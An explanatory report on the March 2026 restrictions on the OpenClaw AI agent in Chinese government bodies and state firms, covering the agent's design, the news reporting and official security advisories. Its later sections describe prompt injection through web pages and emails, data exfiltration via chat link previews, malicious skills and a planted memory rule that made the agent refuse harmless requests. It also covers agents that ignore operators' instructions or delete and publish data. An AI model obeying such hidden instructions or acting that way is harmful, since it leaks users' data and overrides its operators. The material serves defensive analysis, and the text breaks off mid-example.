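# Why China restricted OpenClaw in government bodies and state firms in March 2026: the data-security reasons

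## OpenClaw and the March 2026 notices

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to answer questions and to choose and carry out actions on a computer or online account. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025. By March 2026 it had a mass following in China, where users nicknamed it the "lobster" after its red logo. That month, Chinese government agencies, state-owned enterprises and the largest state banks told staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, or to get approval first.

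These instructions were internal notices, and no public text of them has surfaced. Anonymous sources described them to Bloomberg and Reuters, and the only reason the sources relayed was security. The security risks OpenClaw could pose to a bank or ministry depend on how it works once an employee has installed it.

### One task, step by step

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. The user picks a model from an AI company to serve as the agent's brain (Gordon, 2026, *‘Raise a lobster’*, Fortune). OpenClaw supplies instructions for splitting a goal into subtasks, connections to other software, and a memory. The model provider is the company whose model receives the agent's text and returns its next step. It may be American, such as OpenAI, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek. A user with suitable hardware can instead run a model locally, without an outside provider.

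The gateway connects the parts of OpenClaw. *Gateway architecture*, a page of the project's technical documentation, describes it as a single process that runs continuously on the host computer and holds the connections to all the chat apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Signal. The user talks to the agent through one of these apps, often from a phone, while the work happens on the computer where the gateway runs.

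Suppose an employee who is out of the office asks the agent, by chat message, to find the newest draft budget in a documents folder and email a colleague a summary. Going by the sequence in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the task would run roughly like this:

1. The chat app delivers the message to the gateway. The gateway checks that the sender may give orders and files the message under a session, the running record of one conversation.
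2. OpenClaw assembles the text that the model will see. The new message is only a small part of it. Standing instructions, a list of available add-ons, notes from memory and the earlier conversation go in as well.
3. The assembled text goes to the model provider. The model cannot open a folder itself, so it returns a request for an action, perhaps a command that lists the files in the documents folder.
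4. OpenClaw runs that command on the employee's computer and collects the output, in this case a list of file names.
5. The output joins the conversation, and the longer text goes back to the model, which now requests the contents of the newest file. OpenClaw reads the file and returns the contents in the same way. According to CodeDocs Vault, an unofficial walkthrough of the code, this cycle continues until the model produces a response that calls for no tool.
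6. After a last action that sends the email, the model writes a short confirmation. The gateway passes it to the chat app, and OpenClaw saves the record of the session to disk.

Between the employee's one-sentence request and the single reply, the model made several choices that nobody reviewed. The text of the budget also left the computer, because the model had to receive it to summarise it. Only a locally run model would have kept the text in the building. The documentation gives a default limit of 48 hours for a run.

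### What the agent can reach

According to OpenClaw's security guide, the assistant can execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if the user has connected WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and a program that can run such commands can do nearly everything the person at the keyboard could do, including copying or erasing folders. In the standard configuration for a single trusted user, the agent runs these commands without asking for approval each time, a default the developers call intentional. They also offer a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a command can do, but the user has to switch it on. The guide describes versions later than those in circulation in March 2026, so individual defaults may have been different then. The agent would still have needed access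 to files, commands and messages to be of much use.

By default, OpenClaw works in its own browser, isolated from the one the user browses with every day. Another setting attaches the agent to the user's real Chrome session, with its existing logins. OpenClaw's developers rate this setting as higher-risk because the agent can then act inside the signed-in browser. On an office computer, those logins could include webmail or an internal portal, which the agent could use without a password.

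OpenClaw can access email, calendars and messaging accounts once the user connects them, and many people install it for this purpose. Typical uses in early 2026 were clearing an inbox, booking a restaurant table and checking in for a flight. A phone paired with the gateway, called a node in the documentation, can also give the agent access to its camera, a recording of its screen and its location.

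According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent remembers things by writing plain text files in a folder on the user's machine. It loads one file of lasting facts and decisions at the start of each session and keeps daily notes in dated files. The same disk holds full session transcripts and login credentials for chat apps and model providers. The security guide warns that any program or person with access to the disk can read the transcripts. After some weeks of use, the computer therefore holds a readable record of its owner's work in addition to the original documents.

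Users extend the agent with skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, and sometimes code, for a task such as summarising a web page or operating a particular service. Some skills come with the program, and users can install others with a short command from ClawHub, the public marketplace. OpenClaw's *Skills* advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. A later section covers how attackers have used skills and hidden instructions in web pages and emails.

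OpenClaw's security guide assumes a personal assistant, with one trusted person in charge of each gateway, and acknowledges that no setup is "perfectly secure". It describes company use as acceptable when the team members all trust one another and OpenClaw runs on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own user account and browser profile and no personal accounts signed in. An employee who installs it on an ordinary office computer, alongside work files and private logins, does not meet these conditions. According to the guide, mixing work and personal identities in this way removes the separation between them and makes exposure of personal data more likely.

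### Origin and ownership

Steinberger released the program as Warelay on 24 November 2025. It became Clawdbot at the start of January 2026. He changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, and to OpenClaw three days later. By early March the project had about 247,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

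He published the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Chinese companies could therefore build their own versions without asking him, and they could have kept using the existing code even if someone had bought the project.

In mid-February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and that OpenClaw would "move to a foundation and stay open and independent". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the program would remain "an open source project that OpenAI will continue to support" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

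Some Chinese coverage wrongly reported that OpenAI had acquired OpenClaw. EyeShenzhen's *'AI Lobster' craze sparks innovation — and alarm* (2026), which credits China Daily, Xinhua and CGTN, makes this claim in its opening sentence. OpenAI had hired Steinberger, the lead developer, but had not bought the program, as both parties had said publicly almost a month earlier. The same article also wrongly credits OpenClaw with launching Moltbook, a social network for AI agents started by the American entrepreneur Matt Schlicht. The acquisition claim has some basis, since OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, by Steinberger's account, and had employed him since February.

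The foundation was still a plan when the notices went out in March. OpenClaw introduced it some months later as an American non-profit that keeps the software under the MIT licence. OpenAI is a major donor, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, and the Chinese company Tencent supplies full-time maintainers who work on security and on ClawHub.

### Spread in China

On a Friday in early March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers from its cloud unit install OpenClaw on their laptops for free. The crowd included students, retirees and office workers, according to Gordon. People called setting up and training an agent "raising a lobster". Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install the program in person, and charged again to remove it. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu all adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off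 through their cloud businesses, and several companies released similar agents of their own, including Tencent's WorkBuddy, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Moonshot's Kimi Claw. Xiaomi began limited tests of a phone version, MiClaw. The national supercomputing network also connected OpenClaw services to the workplace apps Feishu and WeCom, and local governments offered subsidies to companies that built on the program. Many of the new users had office jobs, and a large share of office jobs in China are in government bodies or state firms.

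### What the notices told staff

Bloomberg first reported on Wednesday 11 March 2026 that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices "in recent days" warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices for security reasons. Its sources were people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the announcement was private. Bloomberg did not name any of the recipients. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) has the report's opening paragraphs, and ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) has the longer text.

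These sources described differing restrictions, and each detail came from only some of them. Some said that several recipients were ordered to tell their superiors if they had already installed related apps, so that the apps could be checked for security and possibly removed. Some said that certain employees, including staff at state-run banks and some agencies, could not install OpenClaw on office computers or on personal phones that use the company's network. One person said that the ban also covered the families of military personnel. Other notices did not ban OpenClaw outright and required only approval before use.

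The order to declare existing installations suggests that whoever wrote those notices expected to find OpenClaw already in use. It also makes sense for a program that keeps transcripts, memory files and credentials on the machine. An employer that learns of an installation can examine these to work out what the agent has handled, which it could not do if staff quietly deleted everything. This is an inference, since Bloomberg's sources described the checks only in general terms.

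In Bloomberg's text, the phone provision covers only certain employees' personal phones, and only if they use the company's network. The summary line above ThePrint's copy omits both limits and describes employees as "banned" from installing OpenClaw on office computers and personal phones. The difference matters because employers routinely control access to their own networks, but deciding what staff may keep on a private phone at home goes considerably further. The reported extension to military families, which has the thinnest support of the reported measures, would go further still by covering people who may have no employment relationship with the state.

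### Bloomberg's sources and Reuters' sources

Reuters first relayed Bloomberg's report in a short item, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026), and said it could not immediately verify the report. In a fuller article, also dated 11 March, Reuters cited two sources who declined to be named because they were not authorised to speak to the media.

One of the two said regulators had told staff at state-owned enterprises not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a Chinese government agency, said management there had warned staff about safety risks and advised them not to install the software, but had not banned it outright.

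Reuters and Bloomberg agree that state agencies and state enterprises had within a few days cautioned staff against using OpenClaw on office devices, citing security. This is fairly well established, but all the sources are anonymous, so nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether Reuters and Bloomberg spoke to entirely different people. Other outlets add less confirmation than their number suggests. For instance, The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reprints Bloomberg's text, so it does not count as further confirmation.

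The second Reuters source hardly contradicts Bloomberg, which had already reported that some notices stopped short of a ban. The source adds a third, weaker form of instruction. Some staff faced a ban and others needed approval, but staff at this agency received only advice. The source described just one workplace, and others, such as banks, could have had stricter rules.

Bloomberg referred generally to "Chinese authorities" and did not identify who issued any notice. Reuters' first source said regulators had instructed the state-owned enterprises, which suggests that the decision came from above the individual firms but does not establish a single central order. The mix of rules that the reporters found could have resulted from a warning from the top that each ministry, regulator and company turned into its own rule, or from separate decisions by nervous managers who had all read the same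 public warnings that week. The timing makes a shared trigger likely, but the evidence does not show which of these happened.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees central state firms, did not immediately reply to Bloomberg's written questions or to Reuters. Neither news agency quoted from any notice. The exact wording, issuing offices, dates, and any penalties or exceptions remain unknown.

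### What "ban" can mean here

The March 2026 notices were instructions to people who work for the state or its companies and, in one account, to some of their relatives. Nothing in the reporting indicates a law against OpenClaw, and private firms and students could go on using it. The "ban" in headlines is best understood as a workplace rule about where the staff concerned may install the software, strict at some institutions and conditional at others. A requirement of prior approval may come close to a ban in practice if nobody grants approval, but in principle it allows a supervised installation on a separate machine, much like the one OpenClaw's developers recommend to companies.

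The exact scope of the rule is also unclear. Bloomberg's sources mentioned OpenClaw software and "related apps", which may or may not include Chinese products such as WorkBuddy and MaxClaw. The reported wording refers to installing, but by then the big Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers that could run OpenClaw remotely. An employee who used such a server through an office chat account could have given OpenClaw internal documents without installing anything on an office device. Neither report makes clear whether the notices covered this case.

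Some public institutions taught people to use OpenClaw or built tools with it. In the days before the story broke, a research centre under Shenzhen's municipal health commission held an OpenClaw training session that thousands of people attended, and the city's Futian district presented an agent for civil servants that it had built with OpenClaw. Reuters wrote that it was unclear how widespread the ban was and whether it meant the end of such government projects. Peking University's *网信工作动态* (2026), a bulletin on the university's digital work for March, lists a lecture on OpenClaw and a session for sharing experience with it. These cases make it unlikely that a uniform prohibition had been in force across the Chinese state up to that point. None of them shows an institution defying an order, because the Shenzhen projects came before the news of the notices and a lecture doesn't prove that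 anyone ran the program on administrative computers.

The reasons for the restrictions are as thinly documented as their scope. The only reason that sources attributed to the notices themselves was "security". Bloomberg also mentioned President Xi Jinping's view of data as a pillar of national security and official unease about losing control of a potentially ground-breaking technology, while Reuters pointed to geopolitical tensions. These are informed interpretations by reporters who follow Chinese policy, and neither report says that a source found them in a notice.

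Public advisories give fuller reasons than the notices do. A notice binds or advises particular staff and stays inside the institution. An advisory is addressed to users in general, and it recommends precautions without requiring them or forbidding the software. MIIT's vulnerability-sharing platform, the NVDB, had published warnings about OpenClaw before the notices became known. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, also issued an advisory. By 16 March, *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), from Thailand's response team, ThaiCERT, had passed on the Chinese concern about weak default settings combined with high system permissions. The advisories show what worried Chinese security authorities in those weeks. The bodies that issued the notices presumably shared those worries, but this is an inference.

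## What Chinese officials and experts said about the risks

Chinese authorities published at least eight warnings and guides about OpenClaw between 5 February and 22 March 2026. They came from bodies responsible for areas including industrial policy, secrecy, policing and counter-espionage, most of which wrote for companies or users in general. The only statement known to address government agencies specifically came from an account linked to the state secrets administration.

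Staff received the unpublished notices in the days before 11 March. Statements issued after that date cannot have prompted the notices, but they may describe concerns that officials already had.

### The warnings before 10 March

MIIT issued its first alert on 5 February, less than a week after the program took the name OpenClaw. Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026) reported that the ministry's monitoring had found some installations highly vulnerable to cyberattacks and information leaks because they were left on default settings or wrongly configured. The ministry advised organisations to strengthen their security audits and access controls, Devdiscourse's *OpenClaw* (2026) reported the same day. It did not ban the software, and at this stage it treated the danger as careless set-up that a competent administrator could correct.

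Around the start of March, an account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, which oversees the handling of classified information, urged government agencies to be extremely cautious with OpenClaw. It pointed to how fast the program was spreading in China. Downloads from Chinese internet addresses were rising rapidly, and since January the Chinese-language documentation had received more views than any version except the English one.

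In an article on Sunday 8 March, Global Times paraphrased this warning in a single sentence and dated it only to "last week". The paraphrase does not specify which kinds of information the warning covered or whether "extreme caution" meant that staff should not install the program at all. A post from an affiliated account is not a formal order, but this one bears more directly on government data than any other public statement, because it connects OpenClaw with the secrecy system and appeared shortly before the notices came to light. It is also consistent with the mildest instruction Reuters reported, although no evidence links the two.

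A more general secrecy reminder, which Beijing Daily's website published in June 2026, gives some idea of the reasoning, though it covers generative AI at work and does not mention OpenClaw. It bars staff from typing, pasting or uploading three kinds of material into AI applications connected to the internet: state secrets, work secrets (unclassified information whose disclosure would still harm official work) and sensitive internal information. It describes a researcher, surnamed Li, who uploaded core data and experimental results to an AI application to save time on a report, which leaked classified information. Li chose to upload the data, but an agent with access to the same files could send their contents to a model provider while carrying out a vaguely worded request.

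On 8 March the state news agency Xinhua published an introduction to OpenClaw and a risk warning on its WeChat account. CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television, dates two official alerts to 8 and 10 March and calls them the first major formal government warnings about an AI agent platform. That description is doubtful because MIIT had issued its alert a month earlier. The 8 March alert may be Xinhua's article.

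### CNCERT's four risks

CNCERT published its risk notice on the safe use of OpenClaw, *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026), on the evening of Tuesday 10 March. The notice is addressed to "relevant units and individual users". In Chinese official language, a unit is any organisation that employs people, so the phrase covers ministries and state banks as well as private firms.

CNCERT began with the high permissions that OpenClaw needs in order to act by itself, including access to environment variables (system settings that often contain passwords). Jiang (2026), in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*, translates CNCERT's verdict on the default security settings as "extremely fragile". An attacker who found a way in could easily gain full control of the system. According to CNCERT, improper installation and use had already given rise to four serious risks:

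1. **Prompt injection.** Attackers hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may give away the user's system keys.
2. **Mistaken operation.** The agent misunderstands what its user wants and permanently deletes emails, core production data or other important information.
3. **Poisoned skills.** Investigators had confirmed several add-ons as malicious or potentially unsafe. Once installed, such an add-on can steal keys, plant a backdoor and put the computer under an attacker's remote control.
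4. **Software vulnerabilities.** Researchers had disclosed several flaws of medium or high severity, through which an attacker could take over a system and obtain private or sensitive data.

Mistaken operation can happen without an attacker, so keeping intruders out would not prevent it. CNCERT said individuals could lose photos, documents, chat records, payment accounts and API keys, the codes that let a program use an online service. It said finance, energy and other critical industries could lose core business data, trade secrets and code repositories, and warned that whole business systems could stop working. The large state banks are part of the finance industry, but CNCERT did not distinguish between state and private companies.

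CNCERT advised users to keep OpenClaw's management port, which is used to administer it, off the public internet and to require anyone connecting to prove their identity. It also advised running the agent in a container, an isolated software environment, to limit its excessive permissions. Its other recommendations were to keep complete operation logs, avoid storing keys as plain text in environment variables, accept only signed extensions from trusted sources, and install security patches promptly.

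This public advice contains no instruction for government agencies, state firms or banks to avoid installing OpenClaw. All of its measures are meant for people who will run the program. Press coverage has tended to conflate the advice with the internal restrictions. Asia Times reported that "authorities" had told government bodies, state firms and schools to avoid the program, without naming any authority. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* puts both in one headline and attributes the restriction to the central government, although the issuing body is unknown. There is also no basis for attributing the restriction to CNCERT.

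The timing is another reason to doubt that CNCERT's alert was the main trigger. CNCERT published it only the evening before Bloomberg's report, so at least some of the notices were probably older than the alert.

### The office scenario in MIIT's guide

MIIT's NVDB platform followed on 11 March with its "six dos and six don'ts", a guide it drew up with agent suppliers, operators of vulnerability-reporting platforms, and cybersecurity firms. The guide sorted the dangers by use, whereas CNCERT had sorted them by type, and it described four settings: office work, software development and maintenance, personal assistance, and financial trading.

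In the office scenario, an organisation runs OpenClaw internally and connects it to its existing management systems. The agent analyses data, processes documents, and helps with administration, finance and knowledge management. Ministries and bank head offices do much the same work. The NVDB identified three risks in this scenario.

One risk is that an abnormal plug-in or skill can lead to a software supply-chain attack, in which harmful code arrives inside something the organisation chose to install.

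Another risk is that a security problem on one machine can spread through the internal network and cause sensitive information to leak or disappear from the systems and databases connected to the agent. Many organisations guard their connection to the internet more closely than the traffic between their own machines, and an agent installed by an employee is already inside the network.

The NVDB's remaining concern was the lack of audit and tracing, which could leave the organisation breaching its compliance duties. If nobody can reconstruct what the agent opened, sent or deleted, the organisation may be unable to tell whether data leaked, or which data.

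The countermeasures are stricter than CNCERT's. An organisation should put OpenClaw on a separate network segment, isolated from key production systems, and ban unapproved OpenClaw terminals from the internal network. It should test the agent thoroughly before deployment and grant it only the access its task needs (least privilege). It should also forbid unnecessary access across network segments, devices and systems, and keep full logs of what the agent does.

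The prohibition on unapproved agents is the closest public parallel to the notices that required approval before use, but the NVDB wrote the scenario for enterprises and issued it as advice. Elsewhere in the guide, it recommended security tools and antivirus software to Party and government bodies, enterprises, public institutions and individuals, so it probably expected some government bodies to be running OpenClaw.

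The six paired recommendations apply in all four settings:

- Use the latest official version, and avoid third-party copies and old releases.
- Check regularly whether the agent is reachable from the internet, and take it offline if it is. Where remote access is necessary, use an encrypted channel and strong authentication.
- Grant the least privilege, and require a person to confirm deletions, outgoing data and changes to system settings. Do not install the agent from an administrator account.
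- Inspect the code of skills from ClawHub before installing them, and reject any that ask the user to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password.
- Use browser protections and log auditing, and keep away from unknown websites, strange links and untrusted documents.
- Patch regularly and follow official risk warnings, and never switch off detailed logs.

The advice about documents is hard to follow in an office. Staff in a ministry or bank receive letters, applications and attachments from outsiders every day, and reading them is one of the first jobs they would give an agent.

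The NVDB and CNCERT both wanted users to install fixes for OpenClaw itself quickly. The NVDB told users to turn on automatic update reminders, while CNCERT, in its paragraph on plug-ins, told them to disable automatic updates. These instructions do not necessarily conflict, because a reminder still leaves the decision to a person.

### Banks and the central bank's statement

The NVDB's trading scenario concerns agents that fetch market data, analyse strategies and place orders. False information planted in the agent's memory could lead to wrong trades, and attackers who got around the identity checks could take over an account. A malicious plug-in could steal trading credentials. In an extreme case, an agent without an emergency stop could lose control and place orders repeatedly. The NVDB recommended human review, a second confirmation for key operations and a circuit breaker that halts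 trading when something goes wrong. These risks apply to a trading desk, so the office scenario is a better guide for a bank employee who installs OpenClaw to handle email and reports.

At its annual technology conference in Beijing on 11 March, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, called for the financial sector to manage AI in a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" manner, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware presents this as a further warning alongside the measures on OpenClaw. The quoted words are about AI in finance generally, name no product and encourage adoption as much as caution. They show the central bank's general position on AI when state banks were making decisions, but they are weak evidence of why those banks restricted OpenClaw.

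### Industry, police and state security

The day after the NVDB's guide appeared, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre (2026) issued its own warning. The centre, a research institute under MIIT concerned with factories and industrial control systems, wrote for industrial companies that were starting to use OpenClaw in design, production and maintenance.

In the centre's most serious scenario, an agent on a workstation that controls machinery exceeds its authority, ignores an operator's legitimate instructions and issues wrong commands, which could stop a production line, damage equipment or cause an accident. The centre also described two ways data could leak. A malicious plug-in could steal industrial drawings and API keys, or the agent could misread an instruction, call an export or publishing function by mistake, and put process parameters and production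 data that should have stayed isolated on the internet. This second risk goes further than CNCERT's example of a mistaken operation, which was deletion. The difference matters to a state body because it can restore deleted files from a backup but can't reliably recall published ones.

The centre counted more than 80 disclosed vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and warned that an attacker could easily match them to installations visible online. The attacker could then use a compromised agent to automate attacks on the rest of the company's network. In principle, the centre wanted companies to give OpenClaw no system-level permissions, with exceptions only after a security assessment and approval, followed by continuous monitoring. It strictly prohibited connecting OpenClaw directly to an industrial control network.

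On Friday 13 March the national network and information security information centre, part of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the next alert. It warned organisations and individuals about OpenClaw installations open to the internet. The centre found that the default configuration accepted connections from any external address, that remote access required no authentication, and that API keys and chat records might be stored on the machine in plain text (Zhao, 2026, *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*). It also warned that agents could ignore instructions, delete data or steal information when permission controls failed. It advised users to update the program, restrict it to local networks and allow it to run only approved commands.

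Of these bodies, only the police centre published figures on scale. It counted more than 200,000 active OpenClaw installations accessible online worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China, with rapid growth in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Sichuan and Jiangsu. According to CGTN, security researchers found more than 40,000 exposed installations in February, over 60% of which had flaws that could let hackers take control. The two counts may have used different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of growth. Neither count shows how many of the machines belonged to state bodies, and an accessible installation has not necessarily been hacked.

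On 17 March the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-espionage agency, published a safety manual for users. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) summarises the dangers as device takeover, data theft and manipulation, made possible by malicious plug-ins, excessive permissions and weak maintenance. The ministry added that criminals could use a compromised agent to commit fraud or spread misinformation. In Asia Times' translation, the ministry said attackers could extract "core sensitive data, often with stealth exceeding traditional trojans". Trojans are harmful programs disguised as useful ones.

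The ministry's published advice explained how to keep using the agent rather than telling people to remove it. It told users to check the agent's public exposure, permissions, credentials and plug-ins, encrypt data, keep logs, and run the agent in a sandbox. It also suggested treating the agent as a "digital employee" under proper management.

### Keeping OpenClaw off everyday work computers

CNCERT addressed OpenClaw again on 22 March, in joint guidelines with the Cyber Security Association of China that give separate advice to individual users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that individuals should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or an isolated container, not on everyday work computers. They should not run it with administrator privileges, or store or process sensitive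 personal data in its environment. Cloud providers should assess and harden the servers they rent out and protect their supply chains and customers' data. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* also includes the advice against using work computers, addressed to "ordinary users".

This advice is the closest the public guidance comes to the reported workplace rule, and may explain why some readers attribute that rule to CNCERT. But CNCERT and the association published the advice for ordinary users at least eleven days after the notices, along with instructions for installing OpenClaw somewhere safer.

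The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, restricted the data users could put into OpenClaw rather than the program itself. Its checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, explains how to check whether OpenClaw's network port is open to the campus and how to switch on authentication with a random token of at least 32 characters. The university tells users never to store or process classified research data, bank details or university passwords in OpenClaw. This rule depends on each user recognising sensitive material and keeping it out of the agent's reach. A ban on office devices is cruder, but an employer can check compliance by inspecting the machine.

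### Which risks recur

The table compares the six statements that named specific risks. "Remedy only" means that a body recommended a countermeasure without listing the danger. The entries for MIIT's February alert, the Public Security centre and the Ministry of State Security are based on press accounts, so a dash there may mean that a reporter left the risk out.

| Risk | MIIT, 5 Feb | CNCERT, 10 Mar | NVDB, 11 Mar | Industrial centre, 12 Mar | Public Security centre, 13 Mar | State Security, 17 Mar |
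|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak of data | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Excessive or poorly controlled permissions | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Weak settings or exposure to the internet | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named | Remedy only |
| Malicious skills or plug-ins | – | Named | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Harmful errors or loss of control by the agent | – | Named | Named | Named | Named | – |
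| Hidden or manipulative instructions | – | Named | Named | Named | – | – |
| Missing logs or audit trail | – | Remedy only | Named | Named | – | Remedy only |
| Spread through an internal network | – | – | Named | Named | – | – |

Loss of data and excessive permissions appear in every column, so "security", which the notices did not explain, probably referred at least partly to data. Spread through an internal network appears only in the advice that the NVDB and the industrial centre gave to organisations. A private user at home has little to fear from it, but it may be the most damaging risk in the table for a bank or ministry.

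The six bodies' agreement is less independent than the six columns suggest. Three of the columns belong to MIIT or bodies under it, and the industrial centre referred its readers to the NVDB's guide and described malicious plug-ins in almost the same words as CNCERT. As far as their texts and the press accounts show, none of the six bodies identified a Chinese ministry or state bank that had lost data through OpenClaw. CNCERT wrote that serious risks had already emerged but named no victim. The public case for restriction was thus precautionary, based on known weaknesses in the software and on what an office computer holds.

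### Named experts

Wei Liang, vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, told Xinhua that OpenClaw's strong ability to carry out tasks also created severe security challenges. He said the boundary between what it should and should not trust was blurred, and its marketplace for skills lacked strict review. For example, he said, an agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete something, or a skill with malicious code could leak data or give an attacker control.

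Wei also warned against treating a patch as a permanent guarantee. He said the latest official version fixes known flaws, but hackers keep changing their methods. This goes further than MIIT's February alert, which emphasized bad configuration. His practical advice matches the NVDB's six recommendations almost point for point, so he is explaining the ministry's position more than giving a second opinion on it. CAICT also planned to test agents such as OpenClaw against trustworthiness standards from late March, according to Tom's Hardware.

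Bloomberg's report of 11 March mentions an expert interview in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. It remains unclear who that expert was. Wei spoke to Xinhua around the same time on a similar subject, but that is not enough to show that he was the person Bloomberg meant.

Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese cybersecurity company QAX, put more of the blame on users. He told Asia Times that many of them expose the agent's interfaces to the public internet, keep the default credentials and leave unnecessary ports open. Hackers can then scan for these agents, take them over, and use them to enter networks or steal data. Wang recommended running the agent on a virtual machine or a separate device, and said that using a cloud server would keep a breach from affecting local data. This would only partly protect a government office, because employees could still give internal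 documents to the agent on the server.

Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, reached a harsher conclusion in June, after his company had promoted a "safe lobster". He told reporters that the unpredictability of an agent that changes itself would become an unsolvable security problem for company internal networks. Beijing News' *周鸿祎不再做“安全龙虾”了，要做中国版Mythos* (2026) also records that he was promoting a new 360 system for finding software vulnerabilities at the time, so he had a commercial interest. If he is right, isolation and least privilege reduce the damage an agent can do but cannot make it safe to connect to an organisation's main systems.

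China's AI industry alliance took a more hopeful view in a guide that CAICT and Tencent's cloud company helped write. AIIA (2026) describes OpenClaw pilot projects in finance, manufacturing and government services that used private installations, isolated internal networks and minimal permissions. Tencent has a commercial interest because it sells cloud hosting for the agent. The alliance warned that risks in permissions, tool use and maintenance were becoming more apparent as adoption grew, and it did not present the pilots as proof of safety.

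## How an attacker can take data through OpenClaw

An attacker can take data from an office computer running OpenClaw by tricking the language model, planting a malicious skill, breaking in through the gateway or stealing the login details the program keeps on disk. Security updates help against break-ins that rely on known flaws, but much less against tricking the model, because that attack uses the agent's normal functions.

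### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave this name to three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data, such as files or a mailbox
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- the ability to communicate outward, for instance by sending an email or opening a web address

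A language model receives the user's request and the contents of any page or file it opens as one text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences came from the user. If a web page contains instructions to fetch private data and email it to a stranger, there is a good chance the model will comply. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this attack.

Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this form of theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth sending, even if it follows the attacker's instructions. An agent that reads only text written by its user never receives those instructions. An agent that cannot communicate outward may gather the files but cannot send them. An attacker could still cause other harm, such as a false summary or a deleted folder.

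OpenClaw has all three capabilities in ordinary use. A connected mailbox is enough to supply them, because it contains private data, receives emails from strangers, and lets the agent send replies.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of the leaks quickly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could be sent out. They could do this because they controlled the whole product. OpenClaw users choose their own model, accounts and add-ons, so no vendor can block the channel for every combination.

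Limiting an agent's web access may not be enough to stop it from leaking data. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chat service to addresses typed by the user or returned by a companion search tool. Willison (2026) admired the design, but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw in it and tricked Claude into leaking private information.

### Prompt injection and link previews

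To inject instructions, an attacker has to control something the agent is likely to read. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists web pages, documents, emails and messages in public channels as possible entry points. A government office or bank is easy to reach because it publishes its addresses.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, tested the attack on OpenClaw itself in *Taming OpenClaw*. They placed an instruction in a web page that the agent then retrieved. The agent abandoned its user's task and printed the text specified in the instruction. In another test, they planted a false rule in the agent's long-term memory, which caused it to refuse a harmless request in later sessions. A single bad document could therefore influence an agent's work long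 after the user has forgotten the document.

These are individual demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate, and the dictated text was harmless. But an attacker would need to do little more to extract secrets. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which prompt injection led OpenClaw to reveal private keys.

An attacker can get the stolen data out through an ordinary chat reply. Many chat apps show a preview of any link in a message, with a title and a picture. To build the preview, the app requests the page from the server that hosts it. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes how hidden instructions can make an agent write a link to the attacker's server and add private data to the address. As soon as the reply appears, the preview request sends that address, including the data, to the attacker's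 server. Without previews, the user would normally have to click the link for this to happen.

OpenClaw's default Telegram set-up was vulnerable to this attack, but users could stop the automatic leak by switching previews off in the configuration file. PromptArmor demonstrated the leak on a public test site and did not report a real theft.

### One emailed document, stage by stage

Suppose an official has connected OpenClaw to a work mailbox and a folder of internal files, and talks to it through a chat app with link previews. An outsider emails the official a document about a conference, and the official asks the agent to summarise it. The document contains instructions, which a human reader would not notice, for the agent to look for internal papers on a certain subject.

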